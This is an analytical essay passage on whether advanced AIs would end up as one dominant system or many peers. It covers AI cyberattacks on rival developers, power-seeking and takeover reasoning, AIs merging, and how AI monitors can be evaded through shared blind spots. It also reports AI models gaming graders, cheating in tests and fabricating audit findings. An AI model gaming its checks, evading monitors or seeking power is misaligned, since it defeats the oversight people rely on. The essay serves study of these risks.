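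*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the shift depends on companies paying for defence. Rival AI developers probably would, since they have a lot to lose and strong AIs to do the work. But they also depend on power grids and suppliers that may not pay for it. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi expects AI to automate attacks on all systems soon, including old ones that are often tied to critical infrastructure.

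*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models how a defender's AI loses value as the attacker's AI learns to get around it. If the defender is good at detecting intrusions, the attacker invests in evading detection, and if the defender is good at sorting through alarms, the attacker sets off a flood of them. The defender can recover much of the lost value by combining the warning signs from all its systems. If it can connect them fully, the attacker no longer gains an advantage when the defender has more systems to protect.

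Chance makes the outcome less certain than the lag-attack-defence model implies. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), both sides search for a flaw at a steady rate, but luck determines who finds it first. An attacker that searches twice as fast as the defender finds it first two times out of three. A slower defender can therefore still win when there is one flaw, but when there are many, and any one would be enough for the attacker, the defender must find every one first. With ten such flaws, a defender that searches nine times as fast as the attacker does this only about 35% of the time.

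Recovery is also separate from prevention in the same model, because a defender can limit the damage by quickly repairing a compromised system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as permanent, so it must also prevent recovery. A developer with a clean copy of its model on a disconnected computer could lose its whole network and still recover.

### What AI can already break into

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model first beat an earlier AISI network, which was small and weakly defended, only in April.

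*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new network, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It follows many of the usual security recommendations, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, typically taking 15.4 hours and costing $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

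These times are much shorter than the leads between developers. A three-week lead is more than thirty times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests that a model can always succeed at a task its predecessor always failed, even if it is only modestly better overall.

But the test measured attack time with almost no opposition. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A live defender might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that restrict hacking, so we can infer less from the result about criminals using the public model. This matters less here, because a developer that attacked its rivals could disable its own safeguards.

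Results on real software are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, includes tasks that require finding unknown flaws in real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any at the highest level, "Elite". OpenAI nevertheless rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI's results support that rating. OpenAI says a model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

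Breaking into a company's network would also not be enough to permanently disempower a rival AI. The leader would have to reach every copy of the rival's model, including backups, and keep people from rebuilding it. Rivals have full access to their own code and can use their own AIs to look for flaws before the leader does. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that developers start this work before their AIs complete takeoff, which would reduce the time they need for defence during the race.

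### Sabotaging the leader first

The leader's rivals might strike first, while it is still preparing to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to gaining control through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear attacks. Rivals could start with spying and secret sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would respond to specific actions, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals verify more of what they are doing.

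Rivals have a strong motive for sabotage if they expect to lose whether or not the leader can control its AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains why China might see an American superintelligence this way. If the United States controlled the superintelligence, it could interfere with Chinese AI development and build a decisive economic and eventually military advantage. If the United States lost control, the AI could disempower both countries.

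Takeoff time also matters if states can sabotage the leader. It cancelled out above because neither AI could act until its own takeoff was complete, but states already have spies and missiles, so they can act during the leader's takeoff. They are in time if they can notice the danger and carry out the sabotage within the leader's takeoff time plus its attack time (TT + AT). If they need 60 days to notice and 30 days to act, they could stop a leader whose takeoff lasts six months, but they would be much too late if takeoff lasts one month and the attack takes six days.

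The hardest part for rivals is probably noticing that the leader is pulling ahead. Satellites can easily spot a huge new data centre, but not a better algorithm or an unreleased model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models also needed less computing power than outsiders had assumed. If rivals act on weak evidence, they may attack a project that was never a threat.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also has a weakness. A country with missiles on submarines can retaliate after an attack, so its threat still works if it waits. Sabotage has to come before the leader is strong enough to block it, which gives rivals a reason to strike early and the leader a reason to hide its progress. The leader might also doubt that a rival would bomb its data centres, since that could start a war between nuclear powers. Even successful sabotage may only delay the leader, so rivals might have to repeat it.

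MAIM does not make AI safer to build either. Thezvi objects that current methods for making AIs follow instructions will not scale to superintelligence. Any delay MAIM caused would help only if developers used the time to find better methods.

### Would the leader want control?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "AGI" only for AIs that seek power, so their 92% example assumes that a leading AI would have a motive to disable its rivals. They don't try to show that it would. Without that assumption, the chance that one system takes over could be much lower.

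In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a superintelligent AI might lack most of the restraints that make human leaders hold back even when they have a large advantage. The United States, for example, did not use its atomic monopoly after 1945 to take over the world. People often care less about each further gain in power, follow moral rules instead of maximising anything, and are unsure what a bold plan would lead to. They also need the help of many others, who may refuse or turn against them, and conquest usually requires great sacrifices. A superintelligent AI might value each additional resource as much as the last and predict the results of its plans more reliably, and it could rely on copies of itself that share its aims.

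The leader could also have a practical reason to seek control, whatever its final goal. Rivals use resources that the leader could use, and one of them might later overtake it and attack. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the wider argument that advanced AIs would seek power to pursue their goals, and stress that this argument depends on certain assumptions.

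An AI may not try to take power just because power would be useful to it. Power would help most people achieve their goals too, but few attempt a coup. An AI that cares only about finishing its current task has little use for ruling the world. An AI that wants high scores from its grader might be more dangerous, since it could try to take control of the grading, but even that would not require disabling every other AI.

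Whether the leader should attack depends heavily on its goals. Suppose total victory is worth 100 to the leader, a failed attack 0, and sharing the world with its rivals 95. The leader should then attack only if it is more than 95% sure of winning. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose designing AIs with goals like this, so that unlimited power would add little to what they can achieve alongside others. They suggest, for example, making AIs care less about the distant future.

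Fear of rivals could make a leader more willing to attack. If the same leader thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival will later destroy it, peace is worth only 76, and it should attack if it is more than 76% sure of winning. So even an AI that is content with its share could attack because it does not trust its rivals.

If a company or government still controls the leading AI, people may decide whether to disable its rivals, rather than the AI itself. The human restraints Bostrom describes would then apply, but they would weaken as AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. A government might also fear that its rival will strike first.

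A deal could in principle leave both sides better off than a fight, but the political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. Each side may hide or exaggerate its strength, and neither may be able to promise credibly to keep the deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would affect rival AIs. If the follower handed over some of its computing power in exchange for peace, the leader would be stronger and could still attack. Goldstein later applied the same theory to conflict between AIs and people in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, adding that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that nobody can easily see how an AI reaches its decisions. Both make it harder to agree on who would win. AIs that could inspect each other's code, or build something to enforce the deal, might have less trouble with promises than states do.

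## Would peers specialise, drive each other out or merge?

A population of AIs with no clear leader might divide up the work until none can do much alone. Competition might spread some kinds of AI and eliminate others. Rival AIs might also merge into one system if each expects to get more of what it wants that way.

### Many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a world could have superintelligent abilities without any AI that resembles a mind with its own goals. His alternative is *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component. Together they can do anything a general AI could, because one of the services is developing new services.

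Recursive self-improvement would then resemble an industry more than a machine rewriting itself. One system might propose training methods, another generate practice data and a third test the results. Better tools at each step would speed up the others. Drexler thought self-modifying agents were possible, but expected them to lose their value as they became easier to build, because by then the services could already do whatever people wanted from such agents.

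A population like this could last a long time, since a translation system cannot replace a chip-design system. But someone who owned enough services could combine them, so who dominates would depend mostly on the owners. Drexler lists such misuse among the risks, along with the possibility that the services make it easier to build a dangerous agent.

In the comments under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) gives a reason to expect general agents to win anyway. Dai argues that services built for different tasks would have the same problems as the departments of a company. A service might hide its mistakes from the services that rely on it, or exaggerate how much computing power it needs. An agent whose parts all share one goal avoids these problems, so it should improve faster with the same resources. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the main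 argument for services is that they seem easier to build.

That argument looks weaker now. The leading AIs of 2026 are general models, and even specialised teacher models are often a step towards a single general one. But the division of labour in Drexler's picture has survived. Companies give general models bounded jobs and use separate copies to do the work and to check it. So today's specialists are often copies of one model, and they may have less reason to deceive each other than independent services would.

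### Does competition favour selfish AIs?

Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will spread selfish AIs even if nobody sets out to build them. "Selfish" here means behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options. It does better whenever breaking the law helps and nobody notices. A company is also less likely to switch off an AI that its daily operations depend on than one it can easily remove.

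The argument relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs can meet all three, but reply that these are only minimum conditions and that AI development differs from evolution in the wild.

| Condition | How AIs meet it | How AI development differs from evolution in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | AIs differ in their goals, abilities and restrictions | Designers can make large, deliberate changes |
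| Inheritance | New AIs reuse code, data and training methods | Developers also borrow from rivals, so family lines get tangled |
| Differential success | Some AIs spread more than others | People choose which ones to copy, and may prefer obedient ones |

Suppose half of all AIs cut corners, and this makes them spread 10% faster each generation. After 25 generations, they would outnumber the careful ones by almost eleven to one.

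Selection could also change which AIs help each other. In biology, a gene for helping relatives tends to spread if

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Two copies of one model are as closely related as possible, so a habit of helping copies could spread whenever the help benefits the recipient more than it sets back the helper. Hendrycks expects AIs to favour each other over people for this kind of reason. The same habit could also turn a population of individual AIs from different developers into a few large families of copies.

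More than one kind of AI could still survive. Hendrycks expects variety to last because users have different needs and varied groups make better decisions and cope better with change. But companies with weaker designs will copy stronger ones, so many companies could stay in business while their AIs become more alike.

### Who does the selecting?

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, as Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains, and by that standard AIs are still domesticated. Fierce competition among breeders can produce a very gentle dog if gentle dogs are what people want. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AIs very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

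The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think AI development is getting closer to that point. They object that breeders chose animals for traits like fur colour that don't affect how easy they are to control, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, "closing the very gap that enables human control". They add that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry quotes and answers their paper in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

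Boudry replies that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either, and that breeders with different tastes make one selfish type less likely to take over. Müller and colleagues also point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves and the more successful agents get to produce more of them. But Boudry counts this as breeding too, because people chose the coding tests that determine success.

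Boudry is right that people are still doing the selecting, but they can select only for what they can see. In the example above, suppose people find and remove a share *q* of the AIs that cut corners in each generation. The number of these AIs, relative to the careful ones, then changes each generation by a factor of

1.1 × (1 − *q*)

They lose ground once *q* is above about 9%, so even fairly weak checks can reverse the trend. But if some hide well enough that the checks catch only 5% of them, those keep spreading. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria behind.

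Some evidence suggests that breeding for obedience has not fully worked. OpenAI's o3 focused more on what its grader would reward as training went on, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more in METR's tests than any earlier public model. Boudry thinks that language models that appear to deceive are mostly continuing the story they have been given. This may explain why a model misbehaves in a role-play about rogue AI, but it is a poor explanation for a model extracting hidden source code to pass an ordinary test.

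The comparison with breeding also becomes less reassuring as AIs take over the design of their successors. Selection would still be deliberate, but AIs would choose the traits that suit their own goals.

### Why copies make large organisations cheaper

Many industries favour large companies because they can spread fixed costs over more output. But companies eventually stop growing, partly because their people want different things. Employees avoid work, managers expand their own departments, and people spend time monitoring each other. Dai's 2019 post argues that copies of one AI with the same aims would avoid nearly all of these problems, so a company staffed by them could grow much larger.

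A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let a company with *n* workers have fixed costs *F*, and suppose each worker adds a cost *k* for every colleague whose work has to fit with theirs. The cost per worker is then roughly

*F*/*n* + *kn*

This is lowest when *n* = √(*F*/*k*). If *F* is $100 million and *k* is $1, the best size is 10,000 workers. If shared aims cut *k* by 99%, the best size is 100,000. If *k* falls to zero, the best size has no limit.

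Dai also thinks that monopolies in different industries would gain from merging. Suppose one company is the only maker of an engine and another is the only maker of the car that uses it. Each adds its own profit margin, which raises the car's price above the level that would maximise their combined profit. If production is free and the number of cars sold is 100 minus the price in dollars, the separate companies end up charging customers $75 and earning $1,875 between them. A merged company would charge $50 and earn $2,500. Human companies can merge for this reason too, but they then have a larger organisation to manage.

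Shah raised several objections in the comments:

- Even workers with the same aims have to tell each other what they know. Shah's experience of large companies was that the overall plan was too complicated to understand easily. In the simple model, this keeps *k* above zero.
- A merged company can no longer learn as much from seeing which independent companies fail. Dai replied that it could keep separate accounts for each division and close the ones that lose money.
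- Competition law already prevents many mergers, and voters may not want so much power in one place.

Dai answered the last objection by pointing to competition between countries. A government could put copies of one AI in charge of its whole economy and outgrow countries that refused to. Shah asked what would actually eliminate a less efficient country, since countries do not go bankrupt and disappear the way companies do. Dai thought such countries would survive but lose their influence over the future. Dai also admitted that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet central planning to beat free markets, which is a warning against predicting the future from theory.

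Shah's question seems hard to answer unless countries fight or fear that they will. And if every country can build similar AIs, they can all centralise. Economies of scale would then reduce a large population to a few giants, each run by copies of a single system, but something else would have to happen for one of them to become dominant.

### Merging by agreement

Good gave no reason why the first two ultraintelligent machines would agree to join together. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) offered one. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trading means haggling, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each side hides what it knows. Merging avoids much of this but creates the management problems of a larger company.

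AIs might be able to merge without those problems by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then giving it all their information and property. They would need to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

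Suppose that if two AIs, A and B, went to war, A would have a 60% chance of winning and B a 40% chance. The war would destroy 20% of what they were fighting over, and the winner would take the rest.

| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Merger at 60:40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Both do better by merging. Any deal that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is better for both than war, so they may still argue about the terms. A truce with the same split would be just as good if both kept to it, but neither can break a merger later because neither exists separately any more.

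The weighted average needs some care, though. Let *x* be the share of resources that the new AI spends on A's goal. If both goals simply improve in proportion to the resources they get, the new AI maximises

0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*)

This is highest at *x* = 1, so B gets nothing. A 60:40 weighting produces a 60:40 split only if the value of each extra unit of resources falls at the right rate, such as when the value of a share is its logarithm. Otherwise A and B would have to write the split itself into the new AI's goal.

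### Why rational rivals still fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two convincing reasons, and a weaker third, why rational rivals can fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war.

The first is private information. If A and B each believe they have a 60% chance of winning, each expects 0.48 from war, and only a narrow range of deals would satisfy both. If each believes it has a 70% chance, each wants at least 0.56, and no deal can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and proving its real strength can put it at a disadvantage. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew much more than Russia about how their forces compared. Fearon points out that Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely. An AI that has found a flaw in its rival's software has the same problem, because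 the rival would fix the flaw as soon as it saw the proof.

Rivals can also fail to reach a deal when they agree completely about their strength, because neither can commit to keeping the deal. Suppose both know that A's next generation will raise its chance of winning from 60% to 80%. B expects 0.32 from fighting now. If it waits, A will need to offer it only 0.16, which is all B could then expect from a war. Unless A can commit in advance to offering more, B may prefer to fight now, provided most of what is at stake lies in the future. In Fearon's account, B fights to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if A would never attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems like this create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

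A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. A then expects 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 from a surprise attack, and B expects 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44. These add up to 1.04, which is more than the whole, so no division of the stakes can give both sides as much as they expect from attacking.

The weaker reason is that some stakes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars on its own, because rivals can pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A and B could do the same with a 60:40 lottery and save the 20% that a war would destroy. But this works only if the loser accepts the result instead of fighting, which is one way to see why Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible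 stakes are really a commitment problem.

### Could AIs inspect each other well enough?

AIs can reach a deal in some ways that states can't. For example, each could send a copy of itself to a sealed computer, where the two copies compare secrets and work out who would probably win. They would report only the odds, and the computer would erase both copies. This could solve the problem Japan faced, as long as both sides trust the computer.

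A merger could also solve the problem of A's growing strength, since A would no longer exist to take advantage of it. The danger is in the handover, when whoever gives up its resources first is exposed. A and B could reduce this risk by transferring a little at a time. Fearon found that disputes over strategic territory similarly lead to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would change the balance of power a lot. Computing power is easy to hand over in small amounts, unlike the key to a rival's network.

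Whether merging is worthwhile also depends on whether the new AI will honour the deal. Suppose it will with probability *q*, and that otherwise A and B both lose everything. Merging is better than war for A if 0.6*q* is more than 0.48, and for B if 0.4*q* is more than 0.32, so both need to be more than 80% sure that the AI will honour the deal. If war would destroy only 5%, they would need to be more than 95% sure.

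A and B need to be even more confident in the new AI if the alternative to merging is an uneasy peace. If that peace has a 10% chance of ending in the same war, they should merge only if they are more than 98% sure of the new AI. About 89% would be enough if the merged system could get 10% more out of the same resources, as Dai's argument about large organisations suggests it might.

Nobody can check a large AI that well today. A language model has no written goal that a rival could read, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of its aims. More advanced AIs might choose designs that are easier to inspect, especially if this let them make deals that others could not. But a rival could still keep a secret copy of itself on another computer and bring it back after the merger. To rule that out, the AIs would have to inspect every computer large enough to run such a copy.

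Today's AIs also don't own anything. As long as companies and governments control them, AIs could merge only with those organisations' consent or by acting against them.

The process might also stop before only one system is left. Dai considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal. They might need a trusted third party to confirm that everyone had done so, and once only two groups remained, there would be no third party.

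If the last two AIs do manage to merge, the result is a singleton even though neither of them won. This happens in *AI 2027*, where two rival AIs let Consensus-1 replace them. The merged system is also dominant unless its members keep the power to block one another. Preventing any one AI from winning the race is therefore not enough to preserve a population of peers, because the peers could all prefer a deal in which they give up their independence.

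## How would AIs police new entrants, and could they stop one?

Suppose the leading AIs stay separate, and a fifth developer joins the four from the earlier example. Their successors scored 109, 108, 103 and 99 in research ability, and the newcomer's system scores 115. If it is dangerous, the existing AIs have to deal with something slightly more capable than any of them. They would need to do four things, in order:

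1. Notice that the entrant exists, ideally while its developer is still training it.
2. Judge what it can do and what it is trying to achieve.
3. Admit or refuse it. Admission might mean letting it rent computers, trade with others and work on its own successor.
4. Restrain or remove it if it misbehaves later.

A mistake in any of the first three steps lets a dangerous entrant in, but the fourth gives the policing AIs a second chance to stop it. If they notice 90% of dangerous entrants, recognise 80% of those as dangerous and keep out 90% of the ones they recognise, they stop about 65%. Catching half of the remaining entrants after they misbehave would raise the total to about 82%.

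AIs would need surveillance to notice a new entrant, access to the entrant to judge it, and power over it to carry out the last two steps. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that in a Google DeepMind experiment, AI agents that objected to cheating had no tools to stop it.

### Rivals that report each other

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the novelist David Brin proposes leaving most of the policing to competition. He wants AIs to keep each other in check, as rival lawyers and companies do, because he thinks that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating.

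Others can hold an AI responsible only if they know which AI did what. Brin therefore wants every AI above a certain level to have a registered identity and to keep a "soul kernel", a core part of itself, on one particular computer, though the rest could run anywhere. Customers and rival AIs could query the kernel and refuse to do business with any AI that lacked one. Higher-ranked AIs would vouch for weaker ones. An AI that exposed a rival's bad behaviour would gain resources such as memory or processing power, and nobody would have to define bad behaviour in advance.

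The rivals also have to stay roughly equal. *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) suggests rewarding AIs that grow and behave well by letting them reproduce, but only by splitting into smaller AIs that can keep competing fairly. Brin admits this part could be tricky and that some AI will certainly try to cheat. Brin (2026) still regards competition as the only method that has ever tamed human predators.

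A boycott works well against an entrant that needs customers, but does little against one with enough computers to work in private until it no longer needs anyone's permission. A kernel identifies an AI without revealing its aims, so rivals still have to work those out. Rewarding rivals for accusations could also make them less honest. Rosu and Wang trained an auditor that learned to make up alarming findings, and it did so until they changed how they scored it.

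### A nanny or a night watchman

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagines a single AI that does all the policing. It would be as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or quickly making itself more intelligent, and would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

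Goertzel compares the Nanny watching for anyone building something smarter than itself to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison works well if people are building the entrant, but poorly if AIs nearly as capable as the Nanny are building it, because the Nanny can't improve quickly enough to stay ahead of them.

*Nanny AI*, a wiki entry, cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel thinks the Nanny is much easier because its goals don't have to survive radical self-improvement. But people would still have to get those goals right the first time. Goertzel wants the Nanny to listen to people who think it has misunderstood its goals, and concedes that it might misunderstand this instruction too.

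*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* removes the limit on self-improvement. The night-watchman ASI (artificial superintelligence) is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", which only protects people from violence, theft and other violations of their rights. The AI would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of comparably powerful AIs that were not aligned with it. It could block a training run or audit the new system, perhaps supervising its training closely. To avoid holding back other AIs forever, it would keep improving itself or build more capable versions, so that it could safely let other AIs become more capable too.

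Suppose the watchman must be 20% more capable than an entrant to inspect it reliably. It must then reach 138 before it can admit the newcomer that scores 115. Other systems can advance only as fast as the watchman does, and the watchman's aims could change each time it hands over to an improved version of itself. The proposal assumes that people have basically solved the problem of keeping an AI's aims the same through a handover.

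| Step | Brin's rivals | Goertzel's Nanny | Night watchman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Customers and rivals ask for its registration | Worldwide surveillance | Surveillance limited to large threats |
| Judge | Rivals look for bad behaviour | The Nanny relies on being smarter than the builders | The watchman audits it, possibly during training |
| Admit or refuse | Each customer or rival decides for itself | The Nanny blocks anything that threatens its control | The watchman allows AIs up to a rising limit |
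| Act | Rivals denounce it, and it may lose its registration | Robots and other machines under the Nanny's control | A warning, then force |

Goertzel's Nanny and the night watchman are both dominant systems, so using either one to stop dangerous entrants would end the population of peers. One variant of the night watchman would keep two peers. If the United States and China could not agree on a single system, each could build its own. The Chinese watchman might oversee the United States and its allies, while the American one oversaw the rest of the world. The proposal does not settle what would happen if the two conflicted, for instance if the American watchman tried to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese watchman tried to block the intervention. The two would also have to improve at about the same rate, or one would soon be unable to oversee the other.

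Another variant divides the work among three AIs. One decides what to do, a second checks that the decision is within the watchman's limits, and a third carries it out. None of them could do the whole job alone, but a dangerous entrant would need to fool only one of them, provided it picked the right one.

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, extends the idea to space. If one galaxy attacked another, the neighbours might not find out for millions of years, so the paper proposes a watchman in every inhabited star system. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry one. The watchman would remain more powerful than anything else in the new colony, monitor any new superintelligence there, and let further probes leave only if they carried copies of it.

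If the AIs policing the colonies all share one design, they could all have the same bug. Using more designs reduces that risk but makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. If each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, using one design everywhere means a 1% chance that every colony is exposed. With ten designs, there is almost no chance that all are flawed, but nearly a 10% chance that at least one is. Variety is therefore better if the other colonies can survive one failure. Forethought worries that they might not, because a single rogue colony could conceivably trigger a physical process that destroys everything it reaches.

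### When the entrant is ahead of the police

Even well-meaning AI police may fail to catch an entrant that is much more capable than they are. Suppose they catch ten out of eleven dangerous entrants of equal ability, both sides gain equally from greater ability, and each generation adds 50 points on the rating scale that Engels and colleagues used. They would then catch 88% of dangerous entrants one generation ahead of them, 76% of those four ahead and 50% of those eight ahead.

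Small steps keep the police near the top of that range only if they see every step. A developer can train several generations in private, using each one to build the next, so that the police face one large jump when the last system appears. This is already possible on a modest scale, because a police force of public models would not include the better ones that leading companies keep private. Developers could fix this by lending their private models to the police, but they would give up some secrecy.

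The hidden AI might also belong to someone outside the large companies. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a case where someone tells an obedient AI to hide, improve itself and take over. The AI could build self-reproducing factories, underground if necessary, and use them to make itself more intelligent until it finds a way to attack. This could happen without any drift in the AI's aims, so checking how well it follows instructions would not reveal the danger.

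Police AIs can also misjudge an entrant that cooperates fully. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models that mark other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it made some of the same mistakes, and underrated more accurate models, because it marked their answers wrong whenever it did not know the right one. A police AI could similarly mistake a more capable entrant's sound reasoning for an error or an attempt to deceive.

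The policing AIs could refuse any entrant they cannot understand. The developer would then have to make the entrant easier to inspect, and the policing AIs would not have to prove that it is dangerous. This rule is safer, but it gives developers more reason to hide if they think they can avoid detection.

### Do more monitors help?

If a dangerous entrant needs to fool every monitor, adding monitors seems like an easy way to make the police reliable. Five monitors that each miss 20% of dangerous entrants would all miss only 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, if their mistakes were independent. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the entrant belongs to a type that none of them can recognise. The chance that all five miss it is then

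0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.10

The common blind spot makes failure about 300 times as likely, and adding a sixth monitor or a hundredth would hardly help.

Today's models share many mistakes. Kim and colleagues analysed more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. AIs may therefore share more blind spots as they improve.

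*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. When someone averages the estimates of *n* forecasters whose errors have correlation *r*, the result is as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. By this measure, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of models with the same correlation could be worth more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. These are older models, but newer work points the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

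Using AIs from rival companies is an obvious remedy, and it would happen automatically under Brin's proposal. Gorbett and colleagues tested something similar with 15 open models that judged whether simple claims were true. If two monitors miss a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two monitors each miss 20% of cases and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, both miss the same 8.8% of cases, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Reducing ρ to 0.2 lowers this share to 7.2%. Halving each monitor's error rate to 10%, with ρ still at 0.3, lowers it to 3.7%.

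The experiment showed the same pattern. The researchers used two methods to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Under the first method, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under the second, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing better monitors therefore seems to matter more than choosing them from different companies. The claims in this test also weren't designed to fool the models, whereas a dangerous entrant could practise on copies of the monitors until it found something they all missed.

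Police can find some mistakes that their monitors share without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Police could likewise ask each monitor, in separate sessions, whether an entrant is safe and whether it is dangerous. This would not catch monitors that consistently believe a dangerous entrant is safe. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error all judges share causes no disagreement, so their scores alone cannot reveal it.

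Monitors that disagree also need a rule for combining their judgments. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. If policing is similar, one monitor will often spot a danger that the majority misses, so perhaps a single objection should keep an entrant out.

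That rule has a cost. Suppose five monitors make independent mistakes, each missing 20% of dangerous entrants and wrongly objecting to 5% of safe ones:

| Rule | Dangerous entrants admitted | Safe entrants refused |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 0.03% | 23% |
| A majority must object | 5.8% | 0.1% |

Refusing almost a quarter of safe entrants would make the monitors very unpopular with developers. A sensible compromise is to let one objection trigger a longer inspection instead of a refusal. But no voting rule helps if none of the monitors can recognise that an entrant is dangerous.

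### Who acts?

The AIs that police new entrants may all recognise a dangerous one and still leave it alone, because whichever AI confronts it could lose money, computers or its own safety, while the others benefit without taking that risk. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) builds this problem into a game for language models, in which a player can spend one token to take three away from another. Punishing players who cheat makes cooperation more attractive, but each player is better off if someone else does the punishing.

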